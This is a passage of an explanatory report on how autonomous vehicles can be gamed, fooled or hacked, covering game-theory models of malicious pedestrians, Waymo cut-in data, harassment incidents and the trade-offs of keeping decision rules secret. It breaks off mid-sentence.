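# Defences against adversarial manipulation of autonomous vehicle decision systems

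## What it means to manipulate a vehicle's decisions

To manipulate an autonomous vehicle is to act on it so that it makes a decision that serves the manipulator and harms or delays others. An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or lorry that senses the road around it, estimates what other road users will do next, and chooses its own speed and path without a person at the controls. Its makers want it to avoid collisions and obey traffic law, and a vehicle that does both reliably is easy to predict. Someone who can predict its response can exploit that response by stepping out to make it stop, hemming it in so that it cannot leave, or forcing a choice that endangers the people inside.

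Osório and Pinto (2019), in *Information, uncertainty and the manipulability of artificial intelligence autonomous vehicles systems*, distinguish manipulation from the other obstacles to self-driving cars. They expect engineering to solve most of the others in time, because most are technological. Manipulating a predictable vehicle requires no technology. A pedestrian can step out on purpose so that the vehicle swerves off the road with its passenger inside. This exploits a system that is working as its designers intended, and improving the system does not obviously help.

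### From sensors to action

Engineers usually describe the driving system as a chain of four stages. Perception uses signals from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and satellite positioning to work out where the vehicle is, where the lanes run, which objects are near and how fast each one is moving. Prediction estimates where the moving objects are likely to go. Planning compares the paths and speeds available to the vehicle and chooses one combination. Control converts that choice into steering, braking and acceleration. The system repeats these stages many times a second, updating its decision with each new reading of the scene.

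For example, a woman might be standing at the kerb 30 metres ahead of the vehicle. Perception locates her one metre from the lane, and prediction estimates, say, a one-in-five chance that she will step out. Planning weighs the small delay from slowing down against the risk of hitting her, and control brakes gently. If she does step out, the probability rises to one and the vehicle stops.

The decision rule is the procedure, written or learned, by which the vehicle chooses an action from what it perceives. In a four-stage system, most of it is in planning, as limits that the vehicle must never cross (do not enter a space that a person occupies) and as weights that balance delay, comfort and risk. But part of it is in prediction, so two vehicles with identical planners will treat the woman at the kerb differently if one puts the chance that she steps out at 20% and the other at 2%.

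Some makers train a single neural network to do most or all of this work. Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Nobody wrote a rule for such a system about people who step off the kerb, but it still has a decision rule, because the network maps scenes to actions and tends to map similar scenes to similar actions. A teenager who has watched ten robotaxis brake for people in the road knows enough to stop another, whether engineers wrote the braking rule or the network learned it. The difference matters more to the maker, which cannot easily find a learned rule in the network and has to test the vehicle to see what it will do.

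### Gaming, deceptive input and intrusion

Gaming is manipulation through real behaviour that relies on knowing how the vehicle will respond. For example, a driver games a robotaxi by squeezing in ahead of it, knowing that it will brake. Nothing in the vehicle has failed, because the perception system correctly detected the car and its position, and the decision rule responded as its designers intended.

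A deceptive input is an object, marking or signal that someone uses to give the vehicle a false picture of the scene. Activists in San Francisco, for example, have disabled driverless taxis by placing an ordinary traffic cone on the bonnet. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats the cone as an active construction hazard that the vehicle cannot pass. The decision rule works as intended, but the cone triggers it where there is no construction site.

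Intrusion means reading or changing the vehicle's software, models, data or commands without permission. For example, an attacker might log in with a technician's stolen password and alter how the car drives. Osório and Pinto mention researchers who hacked a Tesla Model S and switched off the dashboard and other functions while the car was moving, and a similar case with a Jeep Cherokee.

These routes act at different points in the chain, so a defence at one point can leave the others open. Passwords, encryption and signed software updates may keep an intruder out, but they do nothing about a man standing in the road. Better perception may recognise that a cone is on a bonnet rather than on the road. It cannot expose the late driver, whose car is exactly what it looks like, and it may even help him, because his manoeuvre becomes safer the more reliably the vehicle detects him. Randomness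 in the decision rule might make him hesitate, but an intruder who can rewrite the rule can also remove the randomness.

A defence can also push the vehicle into the opposite mistake. In November 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled its vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. California had by then barred them from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo's software has therefore both stopped for a cone that marked nothing and driven into closed lanes. Making it less responsive to cones would reduce the first fault but could worsen the second. Waymo issued a separate recall the same day, after a collision in which a vehicle had followed a police officer's directions and something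 then briefly obstructed the officer. Vehicles have to obey hand signals, but an impostor could try to imitate any signal they obey.

One route can also make another easier. An attacker who breaks in only to read the decision rule can then exploit it more effectively from the street.

The table compares six kinds of protection across the routes. Among these protections, auditing means examining a system's design, tests, records or incidents against stated requirements, and deliberate uncertainty means randomness that the maker builds into the decision rule. The entries follow from the definitions alone, not from evidence of how well the protections work in practice.

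| Protection | Gaming | Deceptive input | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about the decision rule | Some, until people learn the rule by watching | Some: the deceiver has to guess what will fool the vehicle | Little, once the intruder can read the rule |
| Access control | None | None for objects and markings in the street | The main defence |
| Checking inputs | None: the behaviour is real | The main defence | Some, if the intruder feeds in false data |
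| Auditing | Can reveal repeated abuse afterwards | Can find weaknesses before release | Can find changes that nobody authorised |
| Deliberate uncertainty | The manipulator cannot count on the outcome | Slight: a fooled vehicle may still vary its response | None, if the intruder can rewrite the rule |
| Changing gains and risks | Possible, if the manipulator expects to pay | Possible, if someone can trace the object to a person | Possible, though a remote intruder is hard to find |

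### Where the worry about gaming began

Engineering defences are least effective against gaming. The philosopher Patrick Lin, quoted by Osório and Pinto, described the problem in 2016. Once people generally know how a robot car avoids crashes, he wrote, other drivers "may be tempted to 'game' it", for instance by cutting in front because they know it will slow down or swerve. Osório and Pinto credit Schäffner, writing in 2018, with raising the further difficulty of how the vehicle can recognise people's motives. In the half-second it has to react, someone stumbling into the road looks much the same as someone walking into it on purpose, and the vehicle has to brake for both.

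*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) proposes a mechanism for this concern. It likens a crosswalk to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and whoever swerves loses. On most streets today, pedestrians give way even where they have the right of way, because a collision would harm them far more than the driver and they cannot rule out that the driver is drunk or distracted.

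A simplified version of the trade-off fits in one inequality. Let *r* be the chance that an approaching car fails to stop, *L* the pedestrian's loss if it hits her, and *b* what she gains by crossing now instead of waiting. Crossing pays when

*b* > *r* × *L*.

If a pedestrian considers being hit a million times worse than waiting, she will wait when vehicles fail to yield one time in 10,000 but cross when they fail one time in ten million. These numbers are only illustrative, but the argument is that autonomous vehicles push the failure rate, *r*, toward zero. Millard-Ball adds the condition that sight lines and speeds must leave the vehicle room to brake. Where they do, pedestrians can cross with impunity and cyclists can take the lane. Autonomous vehicles might even cut in front of one another, since each can rely on the other to yield. A good way to win a game of chicken is to act as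 though you would rather die than lose, which an autonomous vehicle cannot do.

UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as writing that, for the passenger, the ride would resemble "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He therefore expects the vehicles to lose time in dense city centres and some trips to shift to walking and cycling.

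Millard-Ball does not present his pedestrians as wrongdoers, and he thinks planners might want a city that puts people on foot first. This makes it harder to decide what a defence should prevent. A pedestrian who crosses where the law gives her priority does nothing wrong, even if she would never have dared to do so in front of a human driver, whereas someone who stands in the lane to annoy the passengers is misbehaving. The vehicle responds to both in the same way, so a defence that deters the prankster will tend to deter the pedestrian who has priority too.

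All of this was a thought experiment, set in a 2050 where autonomous vehicles are the norm. Field observation followed a few years later. In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) reported on road studies with a "Wizard-of-Oz" car, which looks driverless but has a hidden driver. Some members of the public harassed the car, and the researchers called this behaviour griefing, after the online-gaming word for tormenting other players. They published video of it, ranging from playful to aggressive, which they believed to be the first publicly available footage of its kind. These examples show that people harass cars that appear driverless, but not how often they do it.

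Griefing only partly overlaps with gaming. It includes plain vandalism, which requires no knowledge of the decision rule. When a griefer does rely on the vehicle's caution, the *b* in the inequality is amusement or spite rather than time saved. Planners can shorten a pedestrian's wait with a better-timed signal, but that won't deter someone who wants to see the car stop.

### How drivers cut in ahead of a Waymo

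Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for gaming in ordinary traffic. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Waymo has released to researchers. Its 9.1-second recordings track the Waymo car and the vehicles around it ten times a second. The team selected 25,906 scenes from highways and arterial roads and used a detector with eight criteria to find cases where a human driver changed lanes into the space ahead of another vehicle. It found 706 such cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human drivers within 75 metres of the Waymo car. Because both groups come from the same recordings, their roads and traffic conditions are roughly alike.

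The team measured the gap between the rear bumper of the car cutting in and the front bumper of the vehicle behind it at the moment of entry. The median gap was 7.58 m ahead of the Waymo and 9.57 m ahead of human drivers. Speed might have explained the difference, because the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo happened at a median of 51.7 km/h and the others at 37.7 km/h. So the team repeated the comparison using only events in which the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. For these 291 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo and 1,007 ahead of human drivers, the median gaps were 7.51 m and 9.25 m respectively.

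Lin and Millard-Ball would have predicted a difference in this direction, but it is small. Cohen's *d*, the difference between the group averages in units of their spread, has a magnitude of 0.224, and researchers conventionally call anything near 0.2 small. Cliff's delta, which compares the groups pair by pair, is −0.14. This means that if one cut-in is drawn at random from each group, the one ahead of the Waymo has the shorter gap about 57% of the time. The *p*-value is tiny (about 6 in 100 million), but it doesn't measure the size of the difference, because with thousands of events even a modest difference is highly significant.

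The sizes of the gaps are also odd if drivers are bullying the Waymo. Gaps were under 10 m in 68.0 per cent of cut-ins ahead of the Waymo and 51.8 per cent of other cut-ins, but gaps under 5 m, the most aggressive, were rarer ahead of the Waymo (9.1 per cent against 14.4 per cent). Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's dependable braking keeps the shortest gaps from persisting. If they are right, the difference reflects the Waymo's behaviour as well as the other driver's. They also concede that the Waymo keeps a longer following distance than people do, which alone may create the space for some of these cut-ins.

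They also cite speed as evidence of exploitation. The paper reports that the car cutting in was faster than the vehicle behind by a median of 6.90 km/h ahead of the Waymo, against 3.83 km/h ahead of human drivers, and they interpret this as a bolder approach. But a car that enters ahead and travels faster is pulling away, which makes the manoeuvre gentler. The paper also states that in 91.4 per cent of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo, the Waymo was going at least as fast as the car cutting in, which contradicts the reported median. The distances are inconsistent too. The median of the smallest separation during the manoeuvre (12.10 m) exceeds the median gap at entry (7.58 m), which a minimum over the whole manoeuvre should not do. The gap result may well survive a correction, but the speed result should not be used as evidence until there is one.

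Trajectories also cannot show what a driver was thinking. Some drivers may take a short gap because they know the Waymo will make room, which is gaming. Others may correctly sense that it is safer to merge ahead of a car that brakes smoothly and steadily. Alhuraish and colleagues name both possibilities and cannot separate them, although they cite a 2022 field experiment by Soni and colleagues, which found that drivers accepted smaller gaps around an automated vehicle and attributed this to exploitation of its defensive driving. This matters for any remedy that works through blame, because a fine can deter drivers who know they are taking advantage but will puzzle the rest.

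Alhuraish and colleagues do not say when the scenes were recorded or whether a safety driver, an employee ready to take over, sat at the wheel. They cite a 2021 paper for the dataset, so the scenes are probably at least five years old and date from when robotaxis were much rarer. If a person was visible behind the wheel, drivers in the next lane may not have thought of the car as driverless. The effect could be larger today, because people have had time to learn how the vehicles behave. It could also have been a response to one car's cautious driving rather than to the car being driverless.

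Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that motion planners add at least two metres of buffer where a neighbouring car might cut in. The extra space would guard against a collision, but it would probably also leave more room for the next driver to cut in, so it looks like a weak or even counterproductive defence against gaming. They also pose regulators the question of whether autonomous vehicles should vary their behaviour a little so that other drivers cannot exploit it as systematically.

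### The fleet and the interference on record

The best recent count of driverless vehicles comes from a recall of Waymo's whole driverless fleet, which Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put at 4,488 vehicles. The company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited by Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Earlier in 2026 it reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, a figure repeated in UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The worldwide total is higher, since the recall leaves out Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators, the largest of which is Baidu's Apollo Go. The record of interference consists of separate incidents and gives no rate. In Denver, where Waymo began service in September 2026 and runs a little over 100 vehicles, police link one man to at least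 30 attacks with eggs. In San Francisco, an act of vandalism left a passenger helpless inside a Waymo, as Barmann (2026) reported in July in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*. People in other American cities have thrown rocks at the vehicles, tried to run them off the road or set them on fire, according to New York Times reporting cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. Waymo's vehicles drive about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, so these cases are few by comparison, but people don't report minor interference to the police, such as a driver cutting in or a pedestrian not waiting.

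According to the police report, the Denver man stopped his car in front of a Waymo, which is gaming, and then set orange cones around it, which is a deceptive input to the extent that the software reads cones as a closed road. Egging the cars was vandalism and would have worked on any parked car. Waymo reported seven of the incidents and asked for charges. The district attorney's office declined, calling the matter civil because the cars had suffered no damage, though it later began collecting evidence of possible damage. Cuthbertson puts cleaning at $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, while Attack of the Fanboy puts the cost at about $2,000 so far. The man was still unidentified in late November.

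## When predictability pays the manipulator

A person can benefit from a robotaxi's caution by standing in front of it. Osório and Pinto built a small model to work out when the person benefits and how much uncertainty about the car's response would deter them. They call this the malicious pedestrian problem, but the pedestrian stands for anyone who breaks the rules to exploit the car's caution or to hurt the people in it.

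In Osório and Pinto's example, an elderly man is riding in an autonomous vehicle when a young man steps into the road too late for the car to avoid an accident. They suppose that hitting the young man would do more damage than leaving the road, partly because they assume that a young life is worth more than an old one. A car that minimises damage therefore leaves the road with the old man inside. This may be the right decision if the young man stepped out by mistake, but if he did it on purpose, he has used the car to injure its passenger and risked nothing himself.

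### The harm-minimising rule

The model gives the car two options.

- **Action I** protects the people inside. With probability *p* nobody comes to harm, and with probability 1 − *p* the car hits the pedestrian, who suffers a loss *d_pedestrian*.
- **Action O** protects the person outside. With probability *q* nobody comes to harm, and with probability 1 − *q* the passengers suffer a loss *d_passenger*.

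An outcome in which nobody comes to harm counts as zero. Decent people also mind when others get hurt, so the model lets each side feel a fraction α of the other side's loss. The expected harm of Action I is then (1 + α)(1 − *p*) × *d_pedestrian*, and that of Action O is (1 + α)(1 − *q*) × *d_passenger*. The factor 1 + α cancels, so the car does the least harm by choosing Action I if

(1 − *q*) × *d_passenger* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *d_pedestrian*

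and Action O otherwise.

This calculation treats every pedestrian as well-meaning. Osório and Pinto leave out the pleasure a malicious pedestrian takes in hurting people, because the car would otherwise count that pleasure as a benefit to society. They also leave the pedestrian's punishment to the courts.

Suppose *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.75 and both losses are 1. Action I then has an expected harm of 0.5 and Action O has an expected harm of 0.25, so the car chooses Action O.

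### The deterrence threshold

The malicious pedestrian gains *u* when the passengers come to harm. Under Action O he expects to gain (1 − *q*)*u*, which is 0.25 if *u* is also 1. Under Action I he expects to lose (1 − *p*)*d*, where *d* is his loss if the car hits him, and this comes to 0.5 if *d* is 1.

If the manipulator knows the rule and can see that the scene favours Action O, he can ignore Action I. At worst, the passengers escape unhurt and he gains nothing, so manipulation is worthwhile for him however small *u* is. He can also choose where to step out, so he doesn't have to wait for a suitable scene. Osório and Pinto claim only that he has an incentive, not that anyone will act on it.

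Now suppose that he cannot be sure. Let μ be the probability that the car protects its passengers by taking Action I. He expects to gain (1 − μ)(1 − *q*)*u* and to lose μ(1 − *p*)*d*. Manipulation stops paying once the loss is at least as large as the gain, which happens when

μ ≥ (1 − *q*)*u* / [(1 − *q*)*u* + (1 − *p*)*d*].

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold, the lowest probability of a bad outcome for the manipulator at which he expects no net gain from manipulation. Here the bad outcome is that the car takes Action I. With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or one third. At that probability, his expected gain (two thirds of 0.25) and his expected loss (one third of 0.5) are both one sixth.

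The threshold depends on how his possible gain compares with his possible loss. It rises from 1/3 to 5/6 if he enjoys the passengers' harm ten times as much (*u* = 10), and falls to 1/21 if he instead dreads a collision ten times as much (*d* = 10). It stays below 1/2 wherever the harm-minimising rule favours Action O, provided he gains no more from the passengers' harm than they lose and fears a collision at least as much as other pedestrians do. A maker could therefore deter him without protecting passengers most of the time. Osório and Pinto raise μ by adding random noise to the rule.

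### What the manipulator has to know

Osório and Pinto assume that the malicious pedestrian has "perfect information", meaning that he knows the car's algorithm. He needs much less than that, because he acts on his own estimate of μ. With the numbers above, he will step in front of the car whenever he puts μ below one third, and a teenager who has watched ten robotaxis brake may put it close to zero.

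Keeping the rule secret therefore deters only people who become more cautious when they don't know it. Secrecy can also make people bolder, because someone who wrongly believes that the car always gives way will step out in front of it and may get hurt.

The model also assumes that the manipulator judges the scene as the car does. Suppose he puts both losses at 1, but the car has detected a steep drop beside the road and puts the passengers' loss at 3. Action O now has an expected harm of 0.75 against 0.5 for Action I, so the car protects its passengers and his expected loss is 0.5. The risk of misjudging the scene gives him some reason to hold back. But with these numbers, the car's estimate of the passengers' loss must be at least twice his before its decision changes, and he can pick a scene where the estimates would have to differ by even more. He also has very little to misjudge when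 the car has already stopped and he is standing at its bumper.

Two drivers can also disagree about who should go first. Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection*, modelled a junction where some vehicles ignore the right of way. Each vehicle computes a Nash equilibrium, a set of moves in which no vehicle would do better by changing only its own. Law-abiding vehicles take the order of priority from the law, while each malicious vehicle puts itself first, so they are solving different games. A manipulator who knows the other car's method would still need to know which order of priority it uses. The evidence comes from simulations of how vehicles could handle such a conflict and doesn't measure how often drivers cause one.

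### Whether the car can read intent

If the car could recognise malicious pedestrians, it could take Action I against them and Action O for everyone else, and the problem would disappear. Osório and Pinto assume the car cannot tell them apart. According to them, Schäffner's *Caught Up in Ethical Dilemmas* (2018), which raised the question of motives, also warned that people could easily abuse the system.

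With the numbers above, recognising one malicious pedestrian in three would be enough to deter them, provided they knew about it. But each time the car mistakes someone who has stumbled for an attacker, it takes Action I and doubles the expected harm from 0.25 to 0.5. Recognition would also get harder as manipulators learned to fake a stumble convincingly.

Some methods estimate whether a pedestrian will cross, which is different from estimating why. In *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality* (2024), the car estimates whether a pedestrian is a "level-0" agent, who is likely to cross, or a "level-1" agent, who will let the car pass. It also estimates how rationally the pedestrian is behaving, and updates both estimates as the pedestrian moves. In one case, the car first estimates that a crossing is unlikely, then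 revises this when the pedestrian starts to move.

An autonomous vehicle may stay stopped for a person nearby even when that person is obviously hostile. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco stopped a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other people, as Griffith reported in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. Waymo's support line told the passengers that it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. The attack lasted about six minutes, until cheering bystanders distracted the man and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

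Recognising hostility therefore helps only if the decision rule lets the car treat a hostile person differently. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asked whether the Waymo should have tried to escape even at the risk of hitting the attacker or a pedestrian. Lin (2016) had already asked in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* whether a car under attack should speed away, alert the police, stay to preserve evidence or defend itself.

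### Whether the manipulator fears harm

A high μ deters only people who weigh the risk and mind the consequences. A manipulator too angry or drunk to do so can still exploit the car, and uncertainty won't stop him. SFist describes the people who obstruct and taunt Waymos as drunk or just plain angry. Fulop thought his attacker was overcome by extreme anger at the car but not impaired.

Osório and Pinto recognise that some people may value the harm so highly that only a great deal of uncertainty would deter them. Since such people are rare and uncertainty makes the car's decisions worse for everyone, Osório and Pinto question whether deterring them is worthwhile.

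There is better evidence that ordinary pedestrians respond to risk. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) uses a controlled experiment with a physical vehicle to test the Sequential Chicken model, in which two road users approach each other and decide step by step whether to give way. Pedestrians' yielding followed the S-shaped curve that the model predicts, so the chance of yielding rose gradually rather than jumping from never to always. If would-be manipulators respond to μ in the same gradual way, some will still try when μ is just above the threshold, so a maker would need a margin above it. But the volunteers were not trying to hurt anyone, and researchers cannot expose volunteers to a serious risk of injury. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the impatient pedestrians Millard-Ball described than about malicious ones.

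### Cars that mostly brake

The assumption that cars minimise total harm comes from experiments by Bonnefon and colleagues, which Osório and Pinto interpret as showing that people morally expect cars to do this. People may still not want to buy such a car. *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of Bonnefon and colleagues' 2016 paper, raises the question of whether anyone would buy a car that sacrifices a passenger to save ten other people. Moral approval is also not evidence that manufacturers build cars this way.

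A different rule could remove the young man's opportunity. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. If those others include its passengers, nobody can force the car off the road by stepping in front of it. The car would still brake, so people could still delay it.

A broader objection to the model is also based on braking. In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) argues that dilemmas about whom to sacrifice rest on assumptions that conflict given technical limits. In The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, he recalls that he had expected to discuss such dilemmas with engineers at Stanford's automotive research centre, but their lab meetings dealt with how a car should approach a crosswalk.

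The young man's plan has this kind of conflict because he must step out too late for the car to stop, but early enough for it to detect him, compare the harms and swerve. In the model, he is perfectly safe under Action O, but a real swerve can fail. With the numbers above, a one-in-four chance that the car hits him anyway would cancel his expected gain. If he dreads a collision a hundred times as much as he enjoys the passengers' harm, a one-in-400 chance would be enough to cancel it. Anyone who values his life therefore has a good reason not to try this, even if the car minimises total harm.

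Rarity alone is a weaker objection to such dilemmas, because a manipulator can create one on purpose. A car also doesn't have to rank individual lives to prefer Action O. road.cc reported on an old Google patent that weighted possible accidents by severity, using 20,000 for a head-on crash and 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian purely as illustrative figures. A car that minimised expected harm with those weights would risk the head-on crash unless that crash was at least five times as likely as hitting the pedestrian.

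Osório and Pinto also reply directly that most of the losses they have in mind are material, economic, legal or social rather than physical. Action O can then simply mean stopping, and the passengers lose time. Michieli and Badia studied this version of the problem in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). They asked whether pedestrians and human drivers could dominate the road at the expense of vehicles programmed to avoid accidents, and suggested that cities might need new traffic regulations. Griffith describes a 2024 case that involved no swerving or choice between lives, in which two men stood in front of Amina Green's Waymo and harassed her while it waited for them to move.

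This reply preserves the incentive but changes the threshold. Stopping always delays the passengers, so *q* is close to zero and the threshold becomes *u* / [*u* + (1 − *p*)*d*]. Suppose Action I means driving on, the car would then hit the man half the time, and he considers an injury 10,000 times as bad as his amusement is good. The threshold is then one in 5,001. A tiny doubt about whether the car will stop would deter him, much as it makes pedestrians wait for human drivers, but it is hard to imagine a maker programming its cars to drive at people even that rarely.

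If Action I were gentler, μ would have to be much higher. For example, if the car crept forward instead, and this had an even chance of annoying him as much as he was amused, the threshold for μ would be two thirds.

### Whether uncertainty is necessary

Osório and Pinto conclude that uncertainty is "a necessary condition" for a system that nobody can manipulate, but their algebra does not support this as a general claim. A car that always protects its passengers has a μ of 1, which is above the threshold whenever Action I carries some risk for the manipulator. This car is completely predictable, yet with the numbers above, a pedestrian who steps out has an expected loss of 0.5.

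They prove this themselves and discuss passenger priority as an alternative, but object that it is not always the least harmful choice. With these numbers, passenger priority doubles the expected harm. Their conclusion does hold for a car that minimises total harm, in scenes where Action O does less harm. If that car always follows its rule, μ is zero, and a manipulator who knows this has nothing to fear unless something outside the car, such as a fine, changes what he stands to gain or lose.

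Passenger priority is also less of a deterrent to someone who steps into the road to delay a car. A car that puts its passengers' safety first will normally still stop, because stopping rarely endangers the passengers. It would deter the person only if it put avoiding a delay to its passengers ahead of that person's life.

Predictable yielding can even make ordinary pedestrians more patient. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) gives an example in which a pedestrian wants to cross and a car stops with a fixed probability. If she waits, she scores 2 if the car stops and 0 if it drives on. If she crosses without waiting, she scores 1 whatever the car does, because she risks a fine for jaywalking. If she knows the probability, she waits whenever the car stops more than half the time.

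The car's expected score is almost 1 if it stops slightly more than half the time, but about −4 if it stops slightly less often, because the pedestrian then crosses without waiting. Since a real pedestrian has to learn by watching how often the car stops, the paper recommends behaviour that is easy to infer. Randomness meant to deter malicious pedestrians could make the car harder to read, and a pedestrian might then step out when she would otherwise have waited.

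## Secrecy about the decision rule

A manufacturer can leave a manipulator unsure what its cars will do, without changing how they drive, by keeping their decision rule secret. Osório and Pinto call the result external uncertainty because all of the uncertainty is on the human side. The car always takes the action its rule selects, but outsiders don't know the rule, or don't know how the car estimates the probabilities and losses that go into it.

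### What a maker can hide

The general policy is the hardest thing to hide. Anyone who has ridden in a robotaxi knows that it stops for people, and its maker has good reason to say so. The policy's parameters are easier to hide, such as how near the lane a person must stand before the car slows, or how much weight an injury to a passenger gets relative to an injury to a pedestrian. If the car uses a neural network, the same is true of the model weights (the millions of numbers set by training) and the training data (the recordings the network learned from).

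A pedestrian who wants to stop a car by standing in front of it needs to know only the car's policy. A driver who wants to cut in as closely as possible would like to know a parameter or two. Neither has much use for the weights or the training data. An attacker designing a deceptive input can use these to calculate which small change to an image will most disturb the network. Even perfect secrecy about the weights would therefore give a maker no protection against gaming.

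### Why secrecy is free in the model

In the running example, the harm-minimising car leaves the road (Action O) whether or not anyone knows its rule, so the expected harm stays at 0.25. If secrecy leads the manipulator to believe that the probability of Action I, μ, is at least the threshold of one third, he stays on the pavement. To get the same effect by randomising, the car would have to take the worse action a third of the time, which would raise the average harm to 0.33.

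The saving lasts only while the manipulator believes in a danger that doesn't exist. The model also assumes that secrecy doesn't change anyone else's behaviour. In the earlier jaywalker example, a pedestrian who knew that the car would probably stop was willing to wait for it. If the maker hides that probability, she may make a worse decision, even though the car decides as well as before.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and its critics

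Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a military cipher system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Kerckhoffs's principle, as it is now called, is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is known except a replaceable key. Designers who follow the principle assume that the enemy already has the system, but they don't have to publish it.

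An army that loses a cipher key can issue another that works just as well, but a decision rule has no key to replace. Once everyone knows that a company's cars stop for people in the road, the company cannot switch to an equally safe rule that nobody knows. The closest equivalent to a key would be a new random number at each encounter, which is deliberate uncertainty rather than secrecy. By Kerckhoffs's standard, then, a car that depends on the public not knowing its rule is not secure against gaming.

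Modern software is far more complicated than the ciphers of 1883, and programmers can make errors when implementing a sound design. Hoepman and Jacobs (2007) therefore argue in *Increased Security Through Open Source* that the principle should cover the program code as well as the design. They distinguish a system's security, meaning the number and severity of its flaws, from its exposure, meaning the likelihood of a successful attack. Publishing the code adds no flaws, so security is unchanged, but exposure rises at first because attackers can see the flaws more easily. Over time outsiders find and repair flaws, and developers take more care because other people will read their work. Attackers also find flaws in closed code, but only the producer can repair those. Hoepman and Jacobs cite evidence that patches come out almost twice as fast for open-source software as for closed software.

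They limit the argument to general-purpose computers, since the owners of embedded systems (computers built into other machines) usually could not patch them easily. This limit matters less for cars that receive software updates over the air. The bigger difficulty is that gaming exploits behaviour the designers intended. A car is supposed to stop for a person in the road, so people reviewing its code would find nothing there to patch. The case for openness applies to errors that let in an intruder or a deceptive input, and has little bearing on someone who deliberately stands in front of a car to stop it.

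Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tries to reconcile the computer security experts' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the Second World War warning that loose lips sink ships. He argues that disclosure helps attackers by revealing weaknesses they would have missed and helps defenders by teaching them what to repair, and that the balance varies. An army gains little from disclosure because it can pass a repair down the chain of command. Disclosure helps more when a system has many independent users and nobody can warn them privately.

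A robotaxi company, like the army, can send a repair to its whole fleet without announcing the flaw. It therefore has a better argument for keeping technical flaws quiet than Hoepman and Jacobs allow, although a rival whose cars have the same flaw will not hear about it. Disclosing that the cars yield does little to help either manipulators or defenders, because manipulators already know it and it gives defenders nothing to repair.

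Almeshekah, Spafford and Atallah (2013), in *Improving Security Using Deception*, accept Kerckhoffs's principle but think security experts have misread it as a ban on hiding anything. Hiding a system makes an attacker work harder until he discovers what is hidden, so a designer may as well hide it, provided the system's security doesn't materially depend on the secrecy. They also recommend planting false information. In an exercise by a Lockheed Martin team, defenders planted false values after attackers had already stolen sensitive information, and the attackers came to trust the false values over the real ones.

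Decoys inside a computer system work well because legitimate users have no reason to touch them, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. On the street, however, everyone who crosses needs to judge whether a car will stop, so a car that misleads manipulators about this also misleads ordinary pedestrians.

### Cheap attempts and costly ones

For autonomous vehicles, Swire's most useful test is how easily an attacker can try again. Secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can probe a defence repeatedly and learn from each probe, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. According to *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), Swire uses a variable, *L*, for how much an attacker learns from each attack.

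Osório and Pinto summarise Swire's distinction between the cyber world, where attacks take few resources, and the physical world, where each attack takes many and the target may adapt. They call the malicious pedestrian problem a mixture of the two. But exploiting everyday yielding takes few resources, even though it happens in the physical world. People see robotaxis stop for pedestrians all day and can learn from this without attempting anything themselves. Every car in the fleet follows much the same rule, so what someone learns from one car applies to thousands of others.

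The company may not notice that people are learning its decision rule. Aitel (2004), replying to Swire on a security mailing list, objected that digital and physical security differ because you know if someone stole your chair today but may not know if someone hacked you. Testing a robotaxi is similarly hard to detect, because a pedestrian who is doing it looks like any other pedestrian.

The young man who steps out too late for the car to stop has little chance to learn its rule for such cases. He risks his life on each attempt, can't repeat it at will, and will have seen few such crashes, if any. The rule could stay secret for years. He may still guess that a car that always stops for people will also leave the road to avoid them, and if he is confident enough, secrecy won't deter him. The danger probably will, for the reasons given earlier. Secrecy is therefore least needed in the cases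 where it lasts longest, and people who only want to make a car wait will be the first to get around it.

### Learning the rule by watching

Suppose a maker says that its cars refuse to yield one time in three, when in fact they always yield. Someone who sees a car yield once learns little, because under the maker's claim this would happen two times in three anyway. If the claim were true and each encounter were independent, the chance of seeing eight yields in a row would be

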